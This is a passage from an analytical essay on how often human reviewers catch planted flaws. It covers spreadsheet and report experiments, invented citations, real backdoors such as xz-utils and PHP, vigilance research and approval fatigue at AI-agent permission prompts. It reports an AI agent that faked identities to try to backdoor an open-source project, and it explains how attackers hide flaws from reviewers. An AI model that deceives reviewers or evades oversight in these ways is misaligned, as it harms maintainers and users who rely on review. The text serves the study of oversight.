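A spreadsheet is partly a document and partly a program. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta and colleagues asked 30 certified accountants and 30 business students to check six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. The participants found about 55% of the errors, although the researchers considered them simple and conspicuous. The accountants did slightly better than the students, according to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), but people with more spreadsheet experience did not find more errors.

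Later experiments gave similar results. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Detection rates varied widely. In one experiment with experienced spreadsheet developers, fewer than 40% found half of the 14 errors, and fewer than 10% found the hardest three. More than 40% missed even the easiest errors.

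Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, planted 42 errors in a company's expense spreadsheet. They asked 13 professionals, mostly accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students to correct whatever they found.

| Kind of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, such as a sum over the wrong cells | 26 | 79% | 63% |
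| Data entry, such as a number stored as text | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Breach of a company rule, such as overtime for someone not eligible | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Clerical, such as a spelling mistake | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

Almost nobody corrected the spelling, and most of the professionals thought it irrelevant. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same spreadsheet, the researchers warned students that it might contain spelling mistakes, and those students found 66% of the clerical errors. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that people find more of the errors they are asked to find, as code reviewers did when researchers told them to look for security problems.

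One of the formula errors is close to what a dishonest employee might plant. A cell was supposed to warn when spending passed 70,000, but its formula used 7,000. The correct limit was in the instructions on the same spreadsheet. Only five of the 13 professionals fixed the error, though nearly all of them checked the cell twice. Even those who fixed it spent only about 14 seconds on the cell the first time. The formula was valid and its logic was easy to follow, so those who missed the error may have seen no reason to compare the number with the instructions.

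Bishop and McDaid counted only the errors people corrected, so their rates are lower than the share of errors people noticed. For example, one formula took its value from the wrong cell on a different sheet. Five professionals corrected it, and six more saw that it was wrong but replaced it with another wrong formula. If they had been reviewing the spreadsheet for approval, all eleven could have stopped it.

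Groups found more errors than individuals, but fewer than they would have if their members had missed errors independently. In an experiment by Panko, described in *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%, compared with the 95% expected under independence. Bishop and McDaid pooled the results of every possible trio of their students and got 81%, compared with an expected 93%. They also point out that Panko's groups found no new errors through discussion and only combined what each member had already found.

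### Drafts written by AI

In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) gave 639 Chinese undergraduates an AI-generated report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted errors. Four were false citations, which either referred to sources that don't exist or misstated what a real source had concluded. Four were faults of logic, such as reversing cause and effect, and four were conclusions that the data did not support. The students had to mark each error and explain it, and a mark in the right place did not count if the explanation was wrong.

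On average, readers caught 54% of the planted errors. This is weaker evidence of how well people find errors than it seems, because the researchers had tested the errors beforehand and aimed for types that between 20% and 80% of readers would catch. They would have rewritten errors that almost everybody missed, which an attacker would keep.

Students who had spent the four weeks before the test evaluating and revising whole reports drafted by AI caught 61% of the planted errors. Others had spent those weeks writing their own drafts, then accepting or rejecting each change the AI proposed and giving a reason every time. They caught 51%, the same as students who had worked without AI. Accepting or rejecting individual changes is much closer to what people do at most approval gates, but four weeks of it did not measurably improve these students' ability to find errors in a complete document.

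The students' satisfaction with their work was also unrelated to how many errors they had caught.

Medical experts can also accept a wrong suggestion when the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

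A mammogram rating is a single judgement, so these percentages don't transfer to a letter or a report. But the radiologists had everything they needed to reject the suggestion, while a person signing an AI's draft often lacks what they would need to reject it.

### Comparing the rates

The tasks in these experiments differed too much to show that accountants check more carefully than medical researchers. The spreadsheet participants knew that their only job was to find errors, and many of the errors were visible in a single cell. The *BMJ*'s reviewers had to judge a whole study on a subject outside their own field and write a report, and they chose what was worth mentioning. Bishop and McDaid's professionals would have had a higher detection rate if they could have ignored minor errors without penalty, because clerical errors pulled their rate down.

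Most of these studies also leave out false alarms, so the spreadsheet checkers may have done better partly because they were more willing to mark something as an error. Fan and Chang recorded false alarms and adjusted for them when comparing groups, but the 54% is an unadjusted catch rate.

For a single serious error in a long document, the *BMJ* results are probably the better guide, because the reader has to judge the whole argument without being told what to look for. They suggest that readers would catch the error roughly a quarter to a third of the time, and less often if the attacker has chosen it well.

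### Invented citations that passed review

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, and these invented citations offer a rough test of whether reviewers check facts against outside sources. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and its staff confirmed 100 invented citations in 53 of them. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

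In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 citations by type. In 66, the authors, title and publication details were all invented. Another 27 mixed real and false details, for example by crediting well-known researchers with a paper they never wrote. Some included a working link to an unrelated paper, so a reviewer who clicked it might have believed the source existed.

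Ansari argues that the false citations passed because they were plausible in several ways at once. That may explain some cases, but two of the 100 were obviously unfinished. One had "Firstname Lastname and Others" in place of author names and a note that a link would follow. A simpler explanation is that reviewers hardly look at reference lists. If so, an attacker would not need to disguise a false citation.

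The 100 citations can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because GPTZero looked only at accepted papers. There is also no evidence that anyone planted them. They do show that several expert readers can approve the same false statement. Other conferences have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent meeting.

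In medicine such citations seem to be much rarer. Litman's *Reader response* describes an audit that found 4,046 among 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000. A reviewer who looked up all 50 references in every paper would find one every 480 papers on average. It is hard to blame reviewers for skipping this check, which a program can do much faster. But a program that only confirms that a source exists would miss a real source cited for a claim it doesn't support.

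### Why documents differ from code

A code reviewer who doubts a line can run the program with an unusual input and see what happens. Many projects also run automatic tests on every change, although a planted flaw may pass them. A report can't be run or tested this way. If it gives the wrong number of patients, the sentence reads just as well, and nothing fails until someone acts on the number. Spreadsheets fall in between, because a person who changes a suspicious cell can at least see the totals change.

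Readers can sometimes check a document against an outside source. A few of the *BMJ*'s reviewers searched for the papers they had been sent and found the published originals. Some assumed the papers must therefore be sound, but others realised someone had tampered with them and looked harder. Most readers of a false report have no original to find. According to Gizmodo, a Canadian journal of child health published 138 fictional case reports over more than 20 years to protect patients' privacy. Other researchers mistook at least 61 of them for real cases and cited them in peer-reviewed journals.

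Readers miss contradictions even when all the information needed to spot them is on the page. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 people, half of them medical students and most of the rest doctors, to examine the tables and figures of a published heart study. The study contained 39 discrepancies, none of them planted. In one, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a drop of 7, but the table gave the change as −29.3. The readers spent a median of 20 minutes on the paper and found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the readers found none.

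People reading a paper seldom subtract one number from another, even though it is easy. The researchers had asked readers to look for discrepancies, but only 30% later described looking for them in both main tables. Many had been comparing the two groups of patients or thinking about the conclusions. A reader can follow a document's argument without checking any of its calculations, while a computer has to do every calculation in a program it runs.

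Readers may miss more errors when the prose is well written. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that proofreaders catch 85% to 95% of misspellings that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce a different real word, such as "love" for "live". A false statement in a fluent paragraph is more like the second kind, because every word is spelled correctly and only the meaning is wrong. Language models write fluently even when they have the facts wrong. This probably makes their errors easier to accept, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly.

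Changing what the reader sees could fix some of this. When Hossain and colleagues added the relevant history to an agent's requests, people approved far fewer of the unsafe ones. If a discharge note showed the matching part of the recorded consultation beside each sentence, the physician could check one against the other. That would help with invented statements, but the physician would still have to go through the whole recording to find omissions.

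## Whether reviewers are shown the flaw at all: xz-utils and other real backdoors

In nearly all the experiments so far, the material reviewers were given contained the flaw. A real attacker can put it somewhere reviewers won't look. Suppose the material under review contains the flaw in half of all attacks, and reviewers notice it in a third of those cases. Review then stops one attack in six, and would stop only half even if reviewers caught every flaw they were shown.

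The backdoor in xz-utils, a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, is probably the best-documented case. A backdoor is a hidden way into a program for whoever planted it. For years xz-utils depended on one unpaid maintainer.

### How a stranger became the maintainer

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack from emails and code records. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. More patches followed, and in February 2022 the maintainer, Lasse Collin, began merging them.

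That spring, two other people complained on the project's mailing list. "Jigar Kumar" wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer, and "Dennis Ens" suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Cox thinks both complainers were probably fake, partly because many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else online.

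By late June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of 2022 Tan could merge changes directly, so Tan's work no longer needed anyone else's approval. Tan published a first release in March 2023 and did routine maintenance for most of another year. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), an analysis of the project's history, counts only eight commits with malicious code. The rest looked much like the work of an enthusiastic volunteer.

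Collin did review some of the groundwork for the backdoor. In June 2023 "Hans Jansen" sent patches that chose the fastest checksum routine each time the program started, and Collin reworked the final version before Tan merged it. The change could pass for a speed improvement, but it gave the later backdoor a place to attach. Jansen then disappeared until March 2024, when he asked Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the backdoored release.

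### Where the parts were

On 23 February 2024, Tan added some binary files, which people can't read as text, to the project's folder of test data. Developers of a compression program need such files, including damaged ones, to check that it handles them properly. According to a note in the folder, written long before Tan arrived, many of the files were made by hand and had no source that was easier to read. Two of the new files contained most of the backdoor in scrambled form, but they did nothing on their own.

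The step that unpacked them was in a build file, part of the instructions for turning source code into a working program. Tan put this file only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that a project publishes for each version. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), Tan also set the public repository to ignore the file so it would not be uploaded there.

Cox explains in *The xz attack shell script* (2024) that projects like xz normally add generated build files only to the archive. A file missing from the repository was therefore not suspicious in itself. Tan's file was an altered copy of a standard build file.

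The possible reviewers therefore had very different material:

| Reviewer | What was in view | What was missing or hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Co-maintainer | The new test files and Tan's explanation of them | The build file, unless he unpacked Tan's archive |
| Distribution packager | The whole archive, including the build file | The contents of the test files, which were scrambled |
| Outside reader of the repository | The new test files | The build file |

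Collin would have had little reason to unpack the archive. His statement, *xz backdoor*, posted as Larhzu, confirms that Tan created and signed the backdoored archives. The signatures were genuine, but they showed only who made the archives.

Packagers, who prepare programs for a version of Linux such as Debian or Fedora, were the only reviewers who had all the parts of the backdoor. If they had compared the build file with the standard copy, they would have seen a new version number, a later copyright year and a handful of obscure changes. Cox calls this "a fairly plausible set of diffs, in case anyone thought to check." Meanwhile, Tan was emailing Fedora's packager to ask for the update.

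Outside readers had the least chance of finding the backdoor. The build file that switched it on wasn't in the repository, so anyone who built the program from the repository got a clean copy, and no number of reviewers could have found the file by reading that code.

The one clue in the repository was that no test in the first backdoored version used the new test files. A reader would have had to look for a missing test to notice this, and readers of documents often miss omissions too.

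Tan also planted one flaw in plain text. On 28 February, a small typo broke the check for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program may do, so xz would always be built without that protection. Collin is recorded as having committed the change. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo, although Tan may have forged the record. If Collin did see the change, this is the only part of the attack that a reviewer clearly looked at and missed.

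### How Andres Freund found it

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux modify it in a way that makes it load xz's compression library. The attacker could use that library to run any command on a server without logging in.

Freund, a software developer, was using a pre-release version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time. In his announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), a refused login takes about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Over several weeks he traced these symptoms to the compression library, at first assuming that someone had tampered with Debian's own package. He warned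 Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

Freund noticed that a running program was slow and read the code only once he knew where to look. The slowness came from the way the backdoor searched through memory at startup, so a better-written backdoor might have given him nothing to investigate.

Other people had seen some of the symptoms, but strange errors are normally reported to a project's maintainer, who in this case was the attacker. Valgrind errors began appearing on Red Hat's systems on 4 March. Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March and replaced the two test files the next day, saying that the new versions would be easier to reproduce. The new files contained the real fix, a change to the backdoor itself.

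The first backdoored release had then been public for 33 days. It had reached Debian's unstable and testing versions, Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta, which are used mainly by people trying out future software. On the day Freund warned Debian, Tan was still asking Ubuntu to include it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz. Most of those packages gave an attacker no way in, because the backdoor worked through OpenSSH.

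### The Linux attempt of 2003

In 2003 an attacker bypassed Linux's reviewers. The project kept its main source code in a system called BitKeeper and a copy in another system, CVS, for developers who disliked BitKeeper. The attacker broke into the server that held the CVS copy and added two lines of code.

Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains why an expert might have overlooked the planted lines. They looked like a check for a forbidden request, but one line had a single equals sign where a comparison needs two. In the C programming language, a single equals sign sets a value instead of testing it. Here, it would have given full control of the computer to any program that made the forbidden request.

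The change failed because an automatic process compared the two copies every night. Larry McVoy (2003), in *Re: BK2CVS problem*, wrote that he noticed the mismatch in the morning and fixed it that afternoon, less than 24 hours after the change appeared. He thought that without the comparison, someone working from the copy could have unknowingly included the lines in a patch to the main project.

McVoy had found the change without realising what it did. Chad Kitching read the lines on the mailing list and suggested that they were a backdoor. McVoy answered, "Good eyes, I missed that." Scott Robert Ladd (2003) quotes the exchange in a reply.

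### The PHP commits of 2021

On 28 March 2021, two malicious commits appeared in the official source code of PHP, which many websites run on. They carried the names of Rasmus Lerdorf, PHP's founder, and Nikita Popov, one of its main developers, but neither had written them. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) points out that Git, the system that records the changes, lets the person making a commit enter any name as its author.

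The first PHP backdoor commit was labelled as a typo fix. PHP's developers could add code without prior approval, but others routinely read new commits afterwards. According to WeLiveSecurity (2021), Michael Voříšek asked what one line did, and Jake Birchall replied that it ran code sent by a visitor's browser if the text sent began with a certain word. The security blog Secplicity reports that the commit was removed after four hours. The code returned later that day under Popov's name, in a commit labelled as undoing the removal, and the developers took it out again.

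The developers removed the first commit before the backdoor could reach live websites. Birchall could tell what the commit did from a single line, so the case shows that people who read every new commit can quickly catch a plainly written backdoor, but it is much weaker evidence that they can catch a disguised one.

Attackers have since found a way to avoid even this kind of reading. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a campaign called PolinRider had put malicious code into more than 7,600 GitHub projects, most of them owned by individual developers. According to ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026), malware on a developer's computer rewrites the developer's existing commits but keeps the original author, message and date, so a colleague who reads only new changes has no reason to open them.

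### Two lines in four thousand

In the ETHcode attack, a person did review the harmful change before release. ETHcode is an add-on for Microsoft's code editor that helps developers write programs for the Ethereum blockchain. The security company ReversingLabs traced the attack to a pull request submitted on 17 June 2025 from an account created the same day. The pull request offered to modernise the project, which had not been updated for nine months.

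A member of the project and GitHub's AI reviewer both reviewed the request. Their reviews called for minor changes but identified nothing suspicious in the 43 commits and about 4,000 changed lines. Two of those lines were harmful. One added a dependency, an outside package the program needs, with a name very close to that of a package ETHcode already used. The other line loaded the new package, which downloaded and ran another program on the user's computer.

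The diff listed the package but did not show its code. The reviewer would have had to ask why the project needed another package, then find and read the package's code. That code was deliberately scrambled, which would probably have alarmed anyone who opened it.

ReversingLabs' scanner flagged ETHcode before an analyst had examined it closely, and Microsoft had removed the add-on from its marketplace by 26 June, nine days after the request. By then it had about 6,000 installations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The editor updates add-ons automatically unless users turn that off.

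In 2026, review stopped an attempt by an AI agent to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, was taking part in an unrelated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI, it created fake online identities to help win approval. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the pull request included a working bug fix as cover and that a second account vouched for the code. But a bystander read the diff and warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent replaced the code twice, drawing objections each time, and the maintainer refused the pull request.

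The two projects differed in many ways, so the location of the malicious code may not explain the different outcomes. Still, the bystander could find the code by reading the proposed change, while ETHcode's reviewer would have had to look for it elsewhere.

| Attempt | Who approved the change beforehand | What caught it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | Nobody | Nightly comparison of two copies | Under 24 hours |
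| PHP, 2021 | Nobody | Developers reading new commits | About 4 hours |
| xz-utils, 2024 | The attacker, as maintainer | Slow logins and memory errors | 33 days after release |
| ETHcode, 2025 | A project member and an AI reviewer | A security company's scan | Within 9 days of the request |
| AI agent's attempt, 2026 | Nobody | A bystander reading the diff | Before merging |

### Backdoors that nobody has found

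We can't calculate a catch rate from this table because it lists only attacks that somebody discovered and recognised as attacks, and nobody knows how many others there were.

The true catch rate could be higher or lower than the rate among known cases. The known cases leave out backdoors still in use, which would lower the rate, and rejected patches that maintainers took for honest mistakes, which would raise it. One of the Minnesota researchers' planted bugs would have been in the second group if they had not revealed the experiment.

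Even after someone finds a flaw, it may be impossible to tell whether it was planted. Princeton CITP's article mentions a serious bug that appeared in Debian in 2006 and led to suspicions of a government backdoor. A colleague of the author examined it and concluded that it probably wasn't one. A planted flaw that looks enough like a mistake may be recorded as an ordinary vulnerability.

The discovery times are also misleadingly short, because a list of known backdoors leaves out any not yet found. A backdoor planted in 2024 can be on a list compiled at the end of 2026 only if someone found it in under three years.

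The xz backdoor itself might never have been discovered. On 5 March 2024, more than three weeks before Freund's warning, developers of another part of Linux merged a change to reduce the number of libraries it loaded. As a side effect, future versions of OpenSSH would no longer have loaded xz's library, which would have disabled the backdoor.

The cases are more useful for showing the routes a backdoor can take. Kokkonis and colleagues distinguish three: malicious commits, altered release packages and compromised dependencies. The xz attack used all of them, since Tan committed the test files, altered the archive and reached OpenSSH through a library. A team can check whether its reviewers would be shown the malicious code on each route. In many teams that read only diffs, reviewers would probably be shown code from a malicious commit, but not from an altered release package or a compromised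 dependency.

### Matching releases to public source

Arch Linux switched to building xz from its public repository on 28 March 2024, and the operating system Haiku began using copies of the repository on the 30th. Both methods leave out anything that exists only in a hand-made archive, including Tan's build file. Tan could have put the file in the repository instead, but outside readers would then have had a chance to see it.

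In July 2026, Kokkonis and colleagues wrote that open-source development and release processes still lacked systematic defences against backdoors. Their proposed tool, Lily, runs the old and new versions of a program on many automatically generated inputs. It reports behaviour that is absent from the old version and unusual in the new one, then points to the lines responsible.

In tests, Lily detected an average of 83% of backdoored releases and raised false alarms on 4.3% of safe ones. If one release in a thousand contained a backdoor, packagers would investigate about 43 false alarms and have an 83% chance of catching the backdoor. That workload may be acceptable, because Lily narrowed each report to fewer than a dozen lines, even when a release had changed millions. The researchers estimate that it would have stopped three past attacks, including the one on PHP, but xz is not among the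 three.

Another approach is provenance, a signed record of which source code and build process produced a package. npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, supports it. Provenance would expose an archive that someone had altered by hand after the build, but it doesn't show that the source or the build process was safe. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that attackers released a malicious npm package with valid provenance in 2026. Provenance would not have exposed the ETHcode attack either, because the source code that the reviewer approved already called for the malicious package.

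## Whether attention falls with time, rarity and repetition

A reviewer may be less likely to notice a planted flaw on her hundredth review than on her first. In most experiments with planted flaws, people did only one or a few reviews, and the material nearly always contained a flaw. A reviewer who approves real requests sees many in a row, and almost all of them are sound. Her attention might fall because she has been reading for hours, because flaws are rare, or because the requests look alike.

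### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more signs of German submarines the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a six-inch pointer that moved one step around a blank white face every second. They had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements.

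The review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in a two-hour session, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments found the same pattern, usually with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break and improved sharply after a telephone message encouraging them to try harder. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement, because warning people to be especially alert at certain moments made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, add that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or even prevent the decline. Reviewers seldom get such feedback about planted flaws.

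### Do people see less, or report less?

Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether detection falls because people lose sensitivity or because they see as well as before but their threshold for responding rises. In 1963, one team found only a change in threshold, while another found a loss of sensitivity.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues of 138 conditions from 42 studies seemed to favour a loss of sensitivity. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. The average effect was a fall of 0.71 standard deviations.

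Some of that fall may come from how researchers calculate sensitivity. Suppose a watcher becomes more reluctant to respond and her catch rate drops from 84% to 69%. If her sensitivity is unchanged, her false-alarm rate should drop too, say from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6,000. But in a session with 200 ordinary events, she will probably raise no false alarms at either rate, so the experimenter sees only that she caught fewer signals and may conclude that her sensitivity fell.

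Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For some participants, the other words included animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to the two kinds of animal, the threshold had risen but sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that this kind of error occurs but think it is wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

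People may also have lapses, moments when they aren't paying attention at all. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that found lower sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses. Later studies using the same method confirmed only the higher threshold and the lapses. Lapses matter for approval gates because a clearer display can help someone who reads a request and misjudges it, but does little for someone who clicks "approve" without reading.

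### Reading at one's own pace

Mackworth's clock is a poor model of code review. A skipped step on the clock is over in a second, while a line of code stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Reviewers can also slow down, reread or take a break. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent, reviewing the evidence in 1971, expected no fall in detection when signals stay in view.

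Reading mammograms is much closer to code review. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. About one woman in a hundred had cancer. The experts set their own pace, chose when to rest, and typically spent 36 seconds on each woman's images.

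Their cancer detection rate did not measurably change as they assessed up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. They also recalled fewer women for further tests, down from 4.7% to 3.2%, which reduced false alarms.

In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, cancer detections fell by about 5% and false alarms by about 19% over the first hundred cases after a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that experts in both countries may have raised their thresholds for recalling women. In England this may have led to few missed cancers because the experts began by recalling many women with only slight signs of cancer. A code reviewer who already approves nearly everything has less room to raise their threshold for flagging a problem without missing real ones.

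Evidence from other workplaces is limited but fairly reassuring. In one study, airport screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, detected as many simulated threats as screeners limited to 20 minutes.

This evidence doesn't prove that a tired programmer reads code well. The radiologists were specialists doing one familiar task, and following the logic of a large change may be more tiring than examining an image. Fagan, after all, limited inspection meetings to two hours. But half an hour of work is probably not a major reason reviewers miss flaws. The fall from about 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is also hard to attribute to time alone, since a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it.

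### The last file in a diff

Attention can still fall within a single review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change to five short files. Participants were not told that two of the files each contained a planted defect. About half of them saw one defective file first and the other last, and the rest saw the two swapped.

One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2. The other was a missing "break" instruction, which made the program apply two shipping charges instead of one.

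| Planted defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing membership level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Position made a clear difference for the membership defect, but the smaller difference for the missing "break" could easily be due to chance. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they may have missed more in the last file because they spent less time on it. Of the participants, 73% said the position of the membership defect had not influenced whether they found it.

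Code review tools usually list files alphabetically, so an attacker who adds a new file can often name it so that it appears near the end. This takes no extra effort, but it fails against a reviewer who starts with the riskiest file.

Reviewers' comments in real projects show a similar pattern. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests.

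It is less clear that this leads to many more bugs. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it fixed a bug in that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. The association is very weak, and the measure is crude because the later fix may have been unrelated to the earlier change.

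The number of files seems to affect comments more strongly. Each extra file in a pull request reduced any particular file's odds of getting a comment by 8.7%. If that rate holds, ten extra files would reduce the odds by about 60%. Reviewers may have read some of those files without commenting, but a large pull request gives an attacker more files that receive no comments.

### When flaws are rare

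People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2005 with an experiment on visual search, the kind of task baggage screeners do. Researchers had already seen signs of it in a 1969 experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, in which people looked at rows of six discs and reported any row with one slightly larger disc. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were more common, people found a greater share of them but also raised more false alarms, so they had at least become more willing to report one.

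*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* gives miss rates for a monitoring task with common and rare targets. One condition had 16 targets in each block of just under two minutes, and the other had two.

| Targets per block | Missed in first block | Missed later |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29% | About 17% after five blocks |
| 2 | 40% | 76% in the final block |

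People improved with practice when targets were common but got worse when targets were rare. The gap widened over the session, although the figure for any one block is uncertain because there were so few rare targets. Rarity therefore seems to harm detection more as time passes, at least when people are watching a display.

Attention may appear to fade partly because people sensibly adjust to how rare the targets are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies which suggested that participants at first expect more signals than appear, then respond less often as they learn the true rate.

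This could happen in self-paced work too. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a model in which experts looking for rare cancers remain just as able to recognise them, but stop searching each image sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting anything. A code reviewer could likewise skim a file and dismiss a slight doubt because such doubts have always been unfounded.

At a real gate, months may pass between attacks, so flaws there are far rarer than in nearly all the experiments with planted ones.

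### One malicious request in a thousand

Suppose one in 1,000 of the permission requests a developer receives is malicious. If she approves them all without reading them, she is right 99.9% of the time. A careful colleague who catches half of the malicious requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the sound ones is right just under 99% of the time. On accuracy alone, the developer who reads nothing would be rated the better reviewer, although she catches no malicious requests.

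If the colleague reads carefully, spending half a minute on each request, he needs about 17 hours and wrongly refuses 20 sound requests for every malicious one he stops.

Daily experience gives the developer little reason to change. A malicious request comes up about once every ten working days, and approving it may have no visible effect for months. But when she refuses a sound request, the agent stops and she has to sort it out. She therefore notices nearly every unnecessary refusal but almost no dangerous approvals.

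Signal detection theory can show how much rarity would change the decisions of a reviewer who wanted only to be right as often as possible. If a share *p* of requests is malicious, she should refuse a request only when what she sees is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to come from a malicious request as from a sound one. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, that ratio is 999. The table assumes a sensitivity *d′* of 2, slightly higher than that of the people who approved every action in Yan's study.

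| Share of requests that are malicious | Malicious requests caught | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | Less than 0.001% |

Her ability to recognise malicious requests is the same in every row. She catches fewer because each suspicion is more likely to be mistaken.

Being right as often as possible is a bad goal when a single mistake could expose a company's passwords. If approving a malicious request is 100 times as harmful as refusing a sound one, the reviewer should lower her threshold for refusing until she catches 44% of malicious requests and refuses 1.6% of sound ones. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, she should catch 84% and refuse 16%. She would then refuse about 16 sound requests a day, which few developers or managers would tolerate for long.

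Real people probably don't adjust their thresholds this precisely. But the calculation suggests that a conscientious person could drift towards approving almost everything just by learning from what happens at work.

### Repeated warnings

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. People can become so used to a prompt that they stop looking at it, even if they know that a dangerous one will eventually appear.

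In a three-week field experiment published in 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that people heeded warnings about app permissions less over time. The decline was slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing. This suggests that the decline was partly due to the warnings' familiar look, which an attacker can exploit if his request looks like all the others.

Like these warnings, permission prompts from AI agents look alike, interrupt other work and usually turn out to be harmless. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users who repeatedly approve such prompts develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention. They also think that prolonged use of agents weakens the skills people need to supervise them. Their position paper is based on earlier research and doesn't measure how quickly either change happens.

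Reviewers are less likely to habituate to pull requests, because each one contains different code and reviewing it takes more than pressing a button. Still, if one agent's changes have been fine fifty times in a row, a reviewer may well look less closely at the next.

### Reviewers of agents' code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this change in reviews of pull requests written by AI coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Devin. They studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such requests on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. They put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and combined the results.

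| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Formally requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without deciding | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

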